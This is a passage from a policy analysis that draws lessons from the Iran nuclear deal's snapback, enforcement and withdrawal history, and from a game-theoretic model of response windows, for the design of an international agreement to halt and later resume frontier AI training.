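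Automatic extension is an option between a fixed date and a condition. The cap would continue for two years at a time unless the parties voted to end it. The Security Council's August 2020 vote on the Iran arms embargo shows how much this default matters. If Resolution 2231 had continued the embargo until the Council voted to lift it, the United States could have preserved it alone with its veto. An AI agreement should not give one government that much power to keep or end the cap. It could, for example, require a two-thirds majority to end the cap, and require that majority to include both Washington and Beijing only for the first one or two extensions.

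## Restoring limits after a breach

The parties can lift a limit on a set date or after a finding, but they also need a way to restore it if one of them cheats. The Iran deal relied on snapback, under which the UN sanctions that ended in January 2016 would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Governments have invoked it twice. The first attempt failed, and Russia and China still deny that the second took effect.

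### Sixty-five days from complaint to sanctions

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* describe the procedure for restoring sanctions after a breach, and Resolution 2231 gave it legal force. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from a research group that follows the Council, explains how the two texts relate.

1. A party that believes another is breaking its commitments complains to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to resolve the matter.
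2. Any party may then refer it to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. Either side of the dispute may also ask for an advisory board, alongside the ministers or in place of them. Each side names one member and the third is independent. The board has 15 days to give an opinion, which binds nobody.
3. The Joint Commission has up to five days to consider that opinion.
4. If the complaining party is still dissatisfied and regards the breach as "significant non-performance", it may stop carrying out its own commitments, in whole or in part. It may also notify the Security Council.
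5. The notification starts a 30-day clock. If no member has submitted a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must submit one and put it to a vote.
6. If the Council has adopted no such resolution when the 30 days end, the earlier sanctions resolutions come back into force.

The dispute stages last up to 35 days unless the parties unanimously agree to extend them. The Security Council then has 30 days, so the procedure takes up to 65 days without an extension.

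Snapback's voting rule was new. A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Ordinarily, a government that wanted sanctions back would have needed a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Under snapback, the Council voted on whether to continue the relief, so the United States, the United Kingdom or France could each restore the sanctions alone with a veto. Abstentions also favored restoring sanctions, because continuing the relief required nine votes. The eleven abstentions that helped defeat the American bid to extend the arms embargo in August 2020 would have brought the sanctions back in a snapback vote.

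Some accounts credit part of the idea for snapback, the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, to Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister. Snapback gave Western governments a threat that Moscow could not block, so they could accept lifting the sanctions in one step.

### What the procedure lacked

A government could restore some of its own sanctions, but a snapback notification to the UN Security Council could only bring back the provisions of all seven earlier resolutions together. Those resolutions banned uranium enrichment altogether. Iran had ignored that ban before 2015, and the deal had replaced it with a ceiling of 3.67%. Iran had also said it would treat the return of sanctions "in whole or in part" as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so any government that used snapback had to expect to lose the deal.

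Snapback could only restore all the UN sanctions at once, which made it hard to use against a breach that grew gradually. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, suspended it, and did not trigger snapback until August 2025. They had other reasons to wait, including talks between Washington and Tehran that collapsed in 2022. But a smaller penalty would have given them a way to respond in the meantime.

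The procedure was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, together with the resolution that contained it. A notification had to arrive by 18 September to leave room for the Council's 30 days, and a party starting from the first step would have had to complain by 14 August. As the expiry date approached, the E3 had to choose between using snapback and losing it, regardless of how the talks were going.

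A third gap was that neither text explained what happened to standing, the right to complain, when a party left the deal or broke it. Nor did anyone outside the dispute have to confirm a breach. The IAEA had to certify Iran's steps before sanctions could end, but a single government's belief that Iran had seriously breached the deal was enough to begin the process of restoring them.

### The American attempt of 2020

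In August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, the United States told the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. The United States conceded that it no longer took part in the JCPOA, but argued that Resolution 2231 had listed it as a participant in 2015 and had no provision for removing it.

Other Council members dismissed the US attempt to restore UN sanctions because the United States was no longer a participant in the deal, according to Security Council Report. The US had an arguable case on the literal wording, but it was claiming a right under an arrangement whose obligations it had dropped, and it had already reimposed the sanctions it had promised to lift. The Council never held the vote that snapback requires. The US declared the UN sanctions restored anyway and issued new penalties of its own, while other governments acted as if the UN sanctions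 had not returned.

Snapback was supposed to be automatic, but it depended on other governments accepting that someone had validly started it.

### The European notification of 2025

The E3 had never left the deal, and by 2025 they had far more evidence. In a letter of 8 August, the E3 (2025) cited more than 60 IAEA reports over six years and an enriched uranium stock of 8,400 kg, more than 40 times the agreed limit. (The multiple is correct if the 8,400 kg counts only the uranium, because the limit of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride contains about 203 kg of uranium.) Inspectors had lost access to Iran's nuclear sites after Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June.

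The three governments offered to extend Resolution 2231 temporarily if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They reported that Iran had not engaged with the offer. They also wanted the process to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council's rotating presidency.

On 28 August the E3 (2025) notified the Council, "each acting individually in our national capacity". They probably chose this wording so that an objection to one government's standing would not affect the other two notifications.

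Russia had circulated a draft resolution on 24 August, four days before the notification, and China joined as co-author two days later. The draft would have extended the deal's ten-year term by six months, to 18 April 2026. The first version would also have barred the Council from taking up the matter in the meantime, which would have blocked snapback. Russia and China dropped that clause, but the draft still required nothing of Iran in return.

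South Korea, which held the Council presidency in September, submitted the resolution to continue the relief. Only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it on 19 September, five short of the nine votes it needed, according to SGGP's *HĐBA LHQ bác bỏ nghị quyết ngăn tái áp đặt trừng phạt*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that cites the Associated Press. The resolution therefore failed without a veto. Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, pointed to a recent agreement with the IAEA, brokered by Egypt, that would let inspectors into all of Iran's nuclear sites. The Council could have passed a shorter or narrower extension, but that would have required another resolution with nine votes and no veto. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York (28 September in Europe).

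#### The objections

Iran had argued since July that the E3 had forfeited their status as participants. Araghchi wrote that they had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits after the American withdrawal and had kept sanctions that were due to end. The complaint has some substance, because the EU did keep its remaining sanctions in October 2023. But nothing in the deal strips a party of its rights for breaking a commitment, and under such a rule Iran would have lost its rights too, because it had also broken commitments.

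The procedural objection is harder to answer. On the day of the notification, the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called it a breach of the deal's dispute mechanism. Russia made the same point. Under paragraph 37, a notifying party must describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute stages, and the E3 had left their own dispute process suspended since 2020. If the E3 had filed a new complaint on 28 August, the dispute stages would have lasted until 2 October, and the Council's 30-day period would then have run past the expiry date.

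The E3 relied on Resolution 2231, which required only that a participant notify the Council of an issue it believed to be significant non-performance. According to a footnote in the JCPOA, the resolution's provisions are not provisions of the deal. Each side could therefore cite a different text, and no court or arbitrator was responsible for reconciling the two. Drafters of an AI agreement can avoid this by writing the conditions for restoring a limit in one place and naming who decides whether a complaint meets them.

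### Two versions of Termination Day

The same dispute determines whether Iran's nuclear program is still before the UN Security Council. Under paragraph 34 of the JCPOA, Resolution 2231 would end ten years after Adoption Day, "provided that the provisions of previous resolutions have not been reinstated". If the E3's notification was valid, the previous resolutions were back in force three weeks before Termination Day, 18 October 2025, and nothing lapsed that day. If it was invalid, every UN restriction on Iran ended that day and the Council permanently stopped considering the issue.

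Russia and China take the second view. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), the Russian delegation told the Council in September 2026 that it had "concluded its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue". The United Kingdom said at the same meeting that the sanctions bind every UN member. Shipping companies and banks hear opposite accounts of the law from permanent members of the Council.

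#### Enforcement in 2026

The sanctions returned without a vote, but setting up the bodies that enforce them required agreement. Snapback revived the Council's sanctions committee on Iran, named the 1737 Committee after a 2006 resolution, and authorised a panel of experts to investigate violations. In March 2026 even holding a meeting on the subject took a vote, which passed 11 to 2 with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The committee still had no chair, and the American representative accused Russia and China of blocking its work, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. The dispute also delayed the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees, so Pakistan wanted the Iran committee handled separately.

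In April, Russia and China rejected all eight experts whom the UN secretariat had proposed for the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that on 17 September they vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate for a year, although eleven members supported it. The mandate was due to end on 26 September, and the panel had never had any members. France said it would study how to ensure enforcement. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) notes that one option is a monitoring team of willing governments outside the UN. Governments set up such a team after a Russian veto ended the panel on North Korea in 2024.

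The drafters of 2015 removed the veto over restoring sanctions but left it in place for the steps needed to enforce them. They could have given the committee and the panel a standing mandate that came back with the sanctions, including a default chair and a list of experts approved in advance. An AI agreement needs the same precaution for its inspectors, because a cap that returns automatically does little if a rival can then block them from counting chips.

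The dispute also limits any new bargain. The June 2026 memorandum between Washington and Tehran promised an end to UN sanctions, but Arab News pointed out in *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) that the divided Security Council would have had to approve this.

### What the parties can take back

Snapback restored sanctions, at least on paper, but no limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran no longer accepted those limits, and a year later inspectors still could not verify the whereabouts of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

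Iran could still give up the uranium and centrifuges it had gained after 2019, but it would keep the knowledge of how to build and run advanced machines. Iranian engineers had by then operated thousands of them, so even if Iran returned to 5,060 old centrifuges, its engineers could replace those much faster than in 2015. The JCPOA had restricted this learning in advance. For ten years, Iran could use uranium in research on only four advanced types and could not accumulate the enriched product. A limit on research has to hold from the start because inspectors cannot remove what people have learned.

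An AI training halt would face this problem with almost every relaxation. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. The sorting below is an inference from the Iran record.

| What the parties relax | How they could take it back | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the next training run | Refuse or cancel the licence | Nothing, if the run has not started |
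| Remote use of chips in a monitored data centre | Close the account | Whatever the user has already computed there |
| Delivery of chips to another country | Collect them or disable them on site | Any chips that inspectors cannot find |
| Training of a more capable model | Seal or delete every known copy of the weights | Hidden copies, and the developer's experience |
| Publication of training methods | No means | The methods, available to everyone |
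| Contact that lets rivals learn from the leader (diffusion) | No means for past contact | The rivals' faster progress |

A drafter could grant the relaxations in the upper rows on modest evidence and correct mistakes later. Those in the lower rows call for much stronger evidence, and the parties can grant them separately. For example, a certifier might license a training run while the weights stayed in sealed storage and the methods unpublished until it had examined the result. A mistaken license would then remain recoverable for a few months longer.

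### The time a training run takes

Snapback's 65-day procedure was fast enough while the deal was working. Iran then needed about a year to make the material for one bomb, so the procedure would have taken less than a fifth of the warning time. By late 2024 Iran needed only about a week, and could have made the material before the procedure finished.

A large training run also leaves little time. The run's length depends on four numbers:

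Days = FLOP in the run ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, introduced in 2022, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second but spends part of its time waiting for data. If training achieves 40% of the chips' full speed, the data centre performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and completes the run in 2.5 million seconds.

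| H100 chips | Days to complete 10^26 FLOP | Runs completed in 65 days |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 116 | 0.6 |
| 50,000 | 58 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 2.2 |
| 200,000 | 14 | 4.5 |

With 100,000 chips, a developer that ignored the cap could finish one forbidden model before the dispute stages ended and a second before the Council's 30-day stage ended. The Council stage alone is slightly longer than one training run. These figures assume that inspectors notice the breach on the first day. If they notice on the tenth, 19 days of the first run remain.

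An AI agreement would therefore have to reverse this sequence and stop the training run before anyone argues about it. The certifier could order a suspension as soon as it had specified grounds, and a panel would then confirm or cancel the order within a fixed time. The cost of a mistake is tolerable, because developers routinely save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. A wrongful stop of 65 days would idle 100,000 chips for a total of 156 million chip-hours, or about $312 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The loss would be smaller if the chips served existing models in the meantime. The parties could agree to compensate the developer for a wrongful stop, but they could not recall a model that should not have been trained.

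A government could use the power to stop training runs to harass a rival, as the American attempt to restore UN sanctions in 2020 suggests. It could demand a suspension whenever a competitor was close to finishing a run. Suspensions would be harder to abuse if they required grounds that inspectors can measure, such as undeclared chips or a run larger than its licence allows, and if they ended automatically when the panel missed its deadline.

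Paragraph 37 of the Iran deal would be dangerous to copy in an AI agreement. Under it, restored UN sanctions did not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed in line with the deal. This was fair to traders, but a similar exemption for training runs already under way would let a developer finish the model that prompted the complaint.

### Gan's shrinking response window

One measure of the time a breach leaves is a single run, and another is how long a compliant country has before a cheating rival overtakes it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates the second for a pause between two countries and finds that this time shrinks while both sides comply.

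In the main example, the leader is six months ahead of the follower when both stop improving their models. Both continue safety research and keep adding chips, with compute doubling every six months. If the follower then cheats, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first, but the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

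The response window is 12 months at the start of the pause. If the follower cheats later, the gap is the same but the follower has more chips, so its research goes faster. If it cheats after 24 months of honest compliance, the window is 5.74 months.

#### When cooperation stops paying

Gan combines the window with a simple game. Each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If monitoring exposes a secret advance within the window, the other government resumes development and both race.

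Cheating is a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. It stops being attractive once the chance of exposure reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. If monitoring turns up a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of exposure within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Reaching 32% requires

*m* ≥ 0.383 ÷ *w*

so a shorter window calls for more monitoring. Monitoring also costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. That limits *m* to about 0.056. The two conditions are compatible only while the window is at least 6.89 months.

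| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Within the 0.056 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, in this example, at least one government would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to trust the other. Gan also varies the cost of monitoring and the time a country needs to resume development after it discovers cheating. The next table gives the last month in which both governments would still rather cooperate than race.

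| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

By month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, too little time remains for a cheat to catch up before the pause ends. At double the cost, the pause never starts, because deterrence would require a 13.79-month window and the longest available is 12 months.

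The last column is relevant to snapback because 65 days is a little over two months. If a country had to complete a procedure of that length before it could respond, cooperation at the baseline cost would stop being worthwhile at about month 11 instead of month 19. Gan does not discuss the Iran deal, so this application is an inference from the model's delay figures.

#### How far to trust the dates

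The month-18.9 figure depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and Gan acknowledges having no evidence for some of them. The window's downward path is more robust, since it held in every variation Gan tested in which the countries had a window to begin with.

Whether the leader and follower can agree to pause depends heavily on the gap the example assumes between them. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline monitoring cost the two could never agree. Halving that cost would make an agreement possible, because the required window would fall to 3.45 months. Negotiators would therefore need to estimate China's compute as well as its lag.

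Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. That breach would matter little to a government that cared only about arriving first, but it would matter more to one that feared what a rival could do with a temporary lead.

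Deterrence also offers weak protection in the model. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring would catch cheating in time in only 32% of cases. Even if both governments funded as much monitoring as they would accept, about half of secret advances would still succeed (e^(−0.056 × 12) ≈ 0.51). To hold that share to one in ten, they would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they are willing to fund. The model further assumes that every finding is true and that both sides accept it, but after 2025 the members of the Security Council could not agree even on whether the sanctions existed.

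The model's response to a breach is a return to racing, which restores no limit. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to race therefore becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4. Where inspectors can reach the data centre, suspending the offending run avoids this problem because the compliant country does not have to endanger itself to respond.

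The window shrinks because the stock of chips can keep growing during a pause on training. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last workable month in the main example would fall from 18.9 to 10.9. The Iran deal avoided this gap during its first ten years by capping the number of centrifuges as well as the uranium they produced. A halt that also capped the number of installed chips would stop the window from shrinking, although Gan takes the growth of compute as given and does not model such a cap. The cap would be expensive because developers use the same chips to serve customers. Gan does model a cheaper term, which commits both countries to the same verified safety research. This makes the pause safer and so more valuable to each side, which moves the last workable month from 18.9 to 25.5.

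## When a party leaves although inspectors report compliance

Snapback protected the other parties if Iran cheated, but Iran had no comparable protection if another party left, which is how the deal broke down. The United States withdrew on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had reported no breach more serious than two brief heavy-water overruns. The inspectors' findings could not prevent this because, after January 2016, very little of what the United States did under the deal depended on them.

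### What kept American relief in place

The Obama administration never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, asked the State Department why the text had no signatures. Julia Frifield, an assistant secretary of state, replied in November 2015 that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement but reflected "political commitments", according to the legal site Lawfare. She added that its success would depend on verification and not on whether it was legally binding, according to a passage quoted by the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. Inspectors later reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew while Pompeo was secretary of state, and the deal failed.

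According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal*, a president could probably leave a commitment like the Iran deal and restore the sanctions without asking Congress. *Legality of Withdrawing from Nuclear Deal*, on the US Institute of Peace's Iran Primer website, suggests that the Security Council's endorsement may have turned some of the voluntary commitments into legal obligations. That question was still unsettled when the United States left.

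Besides renewing the waivers, the president had to report to Congress. In May 2015, two months before the deal, the U.S. Congress, in the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, required him to determine every 90 days whether he could certify four things:

1. Iran was implementing the agreement fully, transparently and verifiably.
2. Iran had committed no material breach, or had cured any it had committed.
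3. Iran had done nothing, openly or covertly, that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme.
4. Suspending the sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to Iran's steps and vital to American national security.

IAEA reports could largely settle whether Iran was implementing the deal and were strong evidence about breaches. American intelligence agencies also assessed whether Iran was doing covert work. Inspectors could not settle whether the sanctions relief was proportionate, because that depended on how much the president valued the limits on Iran's nuclear program, and two presidents could reach opposite conclusions from the same IAEA report.

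A refusal to certify gave the party leaders in Congress 60 days to introduce a bill restoring sanctions, but did not restore any itself. The bill would move quickly, with only two hours of debate in the House. The act prescribed the bill's wording, except that the sponsors could choose which sanctions laws to bring back. They could not use the bill to change the deal's terms.

### From certificate to withdrawal

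Donald Trump took office in January 2017, and his administration at first certified Iran's compliance. In *A Letter Certifying That the Conditions of Section 135(d)(6)*, Secretary of State Tillerson (2017) told the House that those conditions had been met as of 18 April. Al-Monitor (2017) noted that his assessment matched the IAEA's repeated findings. But Tillerson also announced a review of whether suspending sanctions was vital to national security, which was part of what he had just certified. The administration certified again in July.

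In his 13 October speech, which The Iran Primer's *Trump Speech on Iran* reproduces, Trump mentioned the heavy-water overruns and accused Iran of intimidating inspectors, but the condition he refused to certify was that the relief was proportionate. Two days later Tillerson told CNN that Iran had remedied its violations and was back in "technical compliance". He told CBS that the refusal was a matter of domestic law, not a finding under the nuclear agreement. Nikki Haley, the ambassador to the UN, acknowledged that the Secretary-General's reports had always noted the IAEA's favourable findings, but she argued that the deal was too narrow a basis for judging Iran. The Iran Primer collected both officials' remarks.

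Congress let its 60 days run out on 12 December without passing anything. On 12 January 2018 Trump renewed the waivers and warned that he would leave unless the other parties agreed to fix the deal. The next waivers were due on 12 May, but he announced the withdrawal on 8 May and signed the order that afternoon. He needed no vote in Congress and no finding that Iran had broken the deal, and he gave no formal notice.

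The United States restored its sanctions in stages. The White House promised companies, in a fact sheet, time to wind down their business in Iran. Sanctions on the car industry and the gold trade returned in August 2018, and those on oil and banking in November.

### The reasons for leaving and the replies

Trump (2018), in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, objected most strongly to the sunset clauses, saying that Iran could soon be on the verge of a breakout "even if Iran fully complies". RTÉ's *Is the Iran nuclear agreement back to square one?* recounts that Obama's officials had answered this objection in 2015 by saying that nuclear arms treaties ran for about as long and that Iran's revolutionary generation would be gone after fifteen years. The 1991 START treaty between Washington and Moscow did run for fifteen years, but it limited both sides, so neither would have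 gained an advantage when it expired. The hope about the next generation was a guess. A better reply is that leaving gave Iran a reason to drop all the limits years before any was due to loosen.

Trump also complained that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. He was right, since Iran could contest a request under the 24-day procedure, but withdrawal did not improve inspectors' access. He treated the nuclear archive from Tehran as proof of Iranian bad faith, although the files predated the deal.

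His remaining complaints concerned missiles and Iran's support for armed groups in the Middle East, which the nuclear limits did not cover. Haley made a stronger version of this argument, saying that Iran was breaking the UN arms embargo by arming the Houthi rebels in Yemen, and that General Qasem Soleimani had visited Syria and Iraq despite the UN travel ban. If she was right, Iran was complying with the nuclear limits while violating the other terms of the bargain.

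A CBS interviewer put to Tillerson the European argument that Washington had negotiated with the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons, secured the gains, and pursued other disputes separately. Tillerson replied that the Europeans were "not wrong" and suggested a second agreement alongside the first. By his account, then, the United States could have pursued the missile problem without leaving the deal.

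In October 2017 Trump had also criticised the order of the exchange, saying that Iran had received all the money up front when it should have come at the end. The United States could not take back the reserves Iran had regained in 2016, but it could stop the continuing benefits from oil sales and banking, and it soon did. Holding back relief until the limits expired would have required Iran to meet its obligations for fifteen years before it received any relief, and it is hard to imagine any government accepting that.

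Trump predicted that Iran would come back for a "new and lasting deal". Sokolsky and Miller (2017), in *Trump’s Goals for Decertifying Iran Deal Remain a Mystery*, had expected that Iran would never accept the terms he wanted. No new nuclear deal has followed in the eight years since Trump's prediction. RTÉ describes a draft from the 2026 war, first reported by Axios, that would have barred enrichment for about fifteen years and then allowed it up to 3.67%. The ban would have been stricter than the 2015 terms but temporary, and Iran would have entered it with its stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

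### What the remaining parties could offer

France, Germany and the United Kingdom declared that the Security Council resolution remained binding. On 17 May 2018 the European Commission said it would use a 1996 "blocking statute" to forbid European companies from complying with the American sanctions, and it asked the European Investment Bank to support investment in Iran. These measures could make trade with Iran lawful in Europe, but a commentary published by the Stimson Center (2024) reports that companies would not put their American business at risk. The EU also created a payment vehicle for trade with Iran, but the commentary reports that the EU eventually cancelled it and that trade between Europe and Iran shrank sharply.

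Iran stayed within the limits for a year after the United States withdrew. Washington had let eight buyers of Iranian oil, including China and India, keep importing it for six months, and it ended those exemptions at the start of May 2019. On 8 May, the anniversary of the withdrawal, Iran announced its first reduction in compliance and gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links. They could not, and Iran reduced its compliance further about every 60 days. The last column of the table is an inference.

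| Announced | Limit that Iran stopped observing | What a return would take |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | Stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water | Shipping out or diluting the surplus |
| 7 July 2019 | 3.67% enrichment ceiling | Diluting the uranium |
| Early September 2019 | Centrifuge research | Stopping the machines, though engineers keep what they learned |
| 5 November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow | Removing the uranium and stopping the machines |
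| 5 January 2020 | Number of centrifuges | Dismantling the extra machines |

Iran reduced its compliance in small, announced stages and left time after each for the other parties to respond. It said each step was reversible and that it would return to the limits once they delivered what they had promised. Inspectors kept their access throughout, so other governments could measure how far Iran had moved from the limits.

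Iran's stepwise breaches failed as a bargaining tactic. The governments it was pressing, mainly the Europeans, lacked the means to provide the economic relief it wanted, and the United States, which could have provided it, had left the deal. The later breaches were also harder to undo or to observe. In early 2021 Iran began enriching to 20% and then to 60%. Between those two steps it cut back inspectors' access, and inspectors cannot reconstruct activity that their cameras did not record.

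Both sides could cite the deal's text. *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (Tabaar, 2025) reports that allies of Hassan Rouhani, Iran's president at the time, say paragraph 36 let Iran expand enrichment while technically remaining inside the deal. The paragraph allows a party to stop performing "in part", which gives that reading some support. The three European governments rejected that reading and opened the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, nine days after Iran's fifth step.

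### Why the deal did not survive the withdrawal

The four common explanations are opposition at home, the deal's narrow scope, its weak legal form, and American control of the sanctions relief. Some explain why the United States left, and others explain why one departure was enough to wreck an agreement that all the other parties still supported.

Domestic opposition best explains the decision. The Stimson Center commentary cites a poll taken after the deal was announced, in which 33% of Americans approved and 45% disapproved. Trump had campaigned against the deal, and the Republican leaders of both houses called it "deeply flawed" in statements that the White House collected on the day he left it. But the Republican Congress did not use the fast procedure to restore sanctions in late 2017, and Tillerson and the defence secretary, James Mattis, both favoured staying. The opposition made leaving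 politically easy for a president who wanted to, but did not force him to. The deal also had opponents in Iran, including a sceptical supreme leader, according to Tabaar, but Iran kept to the limits for a year after the Americans left.

Most of the administration's arguments rested on the agreement's narrow scope. The scope cannot explain the timing, because it was the same in April and July 2017, when the administration certified. Tabaar adds that Iran's regional rivals wanted a deal covering missiles and armed groups, so the narrow scope did lose the agreement some support abroad. It is impossible to test whether Iran would have signed a broader agreement.

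The Iran deal's weak legal form let the United States leave quickly, but a treaty might not have prevented the exit. The Federation of American Scientists (2017), summarising a congressional report, notes that the Constitution is "silent as to how treaties may be terminated". The United States left the Senate-approved Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has withdrawn twice from the Paris Agreement on climate change. The deal's weak form was also partly a result of opposition to it, because a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and most senators opposed the deal in 2015.

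The United States controlled the relief, so Iran lost most of the benefit when it left, even though all the other parties stayed in. Foreign companies feared American penalties. The failure of Europe's payment vehicle is the clearest evidence, since the EU had both the will and the legal authority to keep trading. The Stimson commentary, which grew out of a student's term paper, argues that the deal imposed no real consequences on the United States for leaving. Its broader claim that the imbalance of power doomed the deal from the start goes too far, because the same imbalance existed in 2016 and 2017, when the deal was working.

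### Leaving an AI training halt

If the United States or China left a halt on AI training, the halt would probably end for both. When the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran had a reason to keep complying for a year, because Europe might still have replaced some of its lost trade. No third country could offer the United States or China a substitute for the other's restraint. Leaving a training halt would also harm the country that left more than leaving the nuclear deal harmed the United States, since its rival would start training again too. That prospect would deter a government that feared a race, but not one that expected to win it.

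#### Treaty form and national law

A treaty would not stop a determined president from leaving, but the Senate vote would be a useful test of support. An agreement that won 67 votes would have supporters in both parties, which the Iran deal lacked. But requiring Senate approval might mean that a halt a president could have joined alone never starts.

Congress could also write the cap on training compute into law, so that a president who left the agreement would still have to enforce the cap on American developers until Congress repealed it. China would need an equivalent, but outsiders would find it harder to rely on because the Communist Party controls both the government and the legislature.

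A legislature that passes such a law may want its own regular review, as Congress did in 2015. It could let the certifier judge compliance and keep national interest out of the review. A government that thought the halt no longer served its interests would then have to withdraw openly and give its reasons, instead of getting the same result by declining to sign a certificate.

#### Notice

Finke recommends that any party leaving an AI agreement give four months' notice. The figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. The notice period would need to be shorter if construction became faster or if the signatories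 discovered the project late.

Four months' notice of withdrawal is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that an earlier study compared. New START, the 2010 arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required three months, the Paris Agreement requires a year, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on the needs of the government that leaves, but the governments that stay have an interest in it too. Since a large training run can take only about a month, a government that left without notice might finish a model before its rival had prepared one. Drafters could prevent this by keeping the cap and the inspections in force during the notice period and releasing every party on the same day. Finke does not propose a common release date, which has the drawback that each side would spend the four months preparing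 to race.

The Iran case suggests that a notice period is more reliably useful for preparing for a party's exit than for persuading it to stay. Trump publicly warned in January 2018, 116 days before he left the deal, which is almost exactly the notice period that Finke recommends. He left even though European governments spent those months trying to meet his objections.

#### Decisions that nobody has to renew

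An AI halt could have the same weakness as the American waivers, except that the restrictions would lapse instead of the relief. If a president enforced the cap through an emergency order that expired every year, a successor could end the halt by not renewing it. The legal authority for the cap should continue until someone acts to end it.

Likewise, once the certifier has approved a larger training run, no government should need to renew that approval. Relief that one country supplies, such as American licences for chip exports to China, would be as fragile as the Iran waivers, because Washington could stop it at any time. A higher training cap would be more durable because no single country supplies it. This would protect approved runs from changes of government, but the certifier could still suspend a run after a breach.

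#### The need for an exit

One objection to making exit harder is that states will not sign an agreement they cannot leave, and Finke largely accepts it. Governments' views of AI may change quickly, and a government that feels trapped is more likely to break the agreement than to keep it. All eight treaties in Finke's survey let parties leave. Finke would omit a withdrawal clause only if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

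The Iran deal had no withdrawal clause, but the United States left anyway. Without a clause, the deal required no notice and did not list the rights a departing party would lose, so Washington could still claim in 2020 that it was entitled to trigger snapback. Including a withdrawal clause is therefore a small concession, because a powerful government can leave without one.

Drafters could also bar withdrawal for an initial period, as the Paris Agreement did for three years. The United States announced early that it would leave but had to wait, and it rejoined under a new president soon after its withdrawal took effect. The delay did not make the previous administration carry out the agreement in the meantime. In an AI halt, a government that trained a forbidden model while still formally a member would be in breach.

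Some researchers have proposed a stronger safeguard, in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop training by withholding them. A government that left the agreement could then not resume training at will. Finke assumes that no such system exists. A government that refused to sign an agreement without an exit would like this system even less, because a rival could withhold its key in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI.

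## What could be certified before AI training resumes

The IAEA's January 2016 report could trigger Iran's first sanctions relief because it covered things inspectors could count or measure. The parties to an AI training halt would need a report of their own before they raised the cap on training compute. The published proposals describe, mostly in outline, what such a report would have to establish, and they differ on how much certainty to require.

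### How published proposals would end a halt

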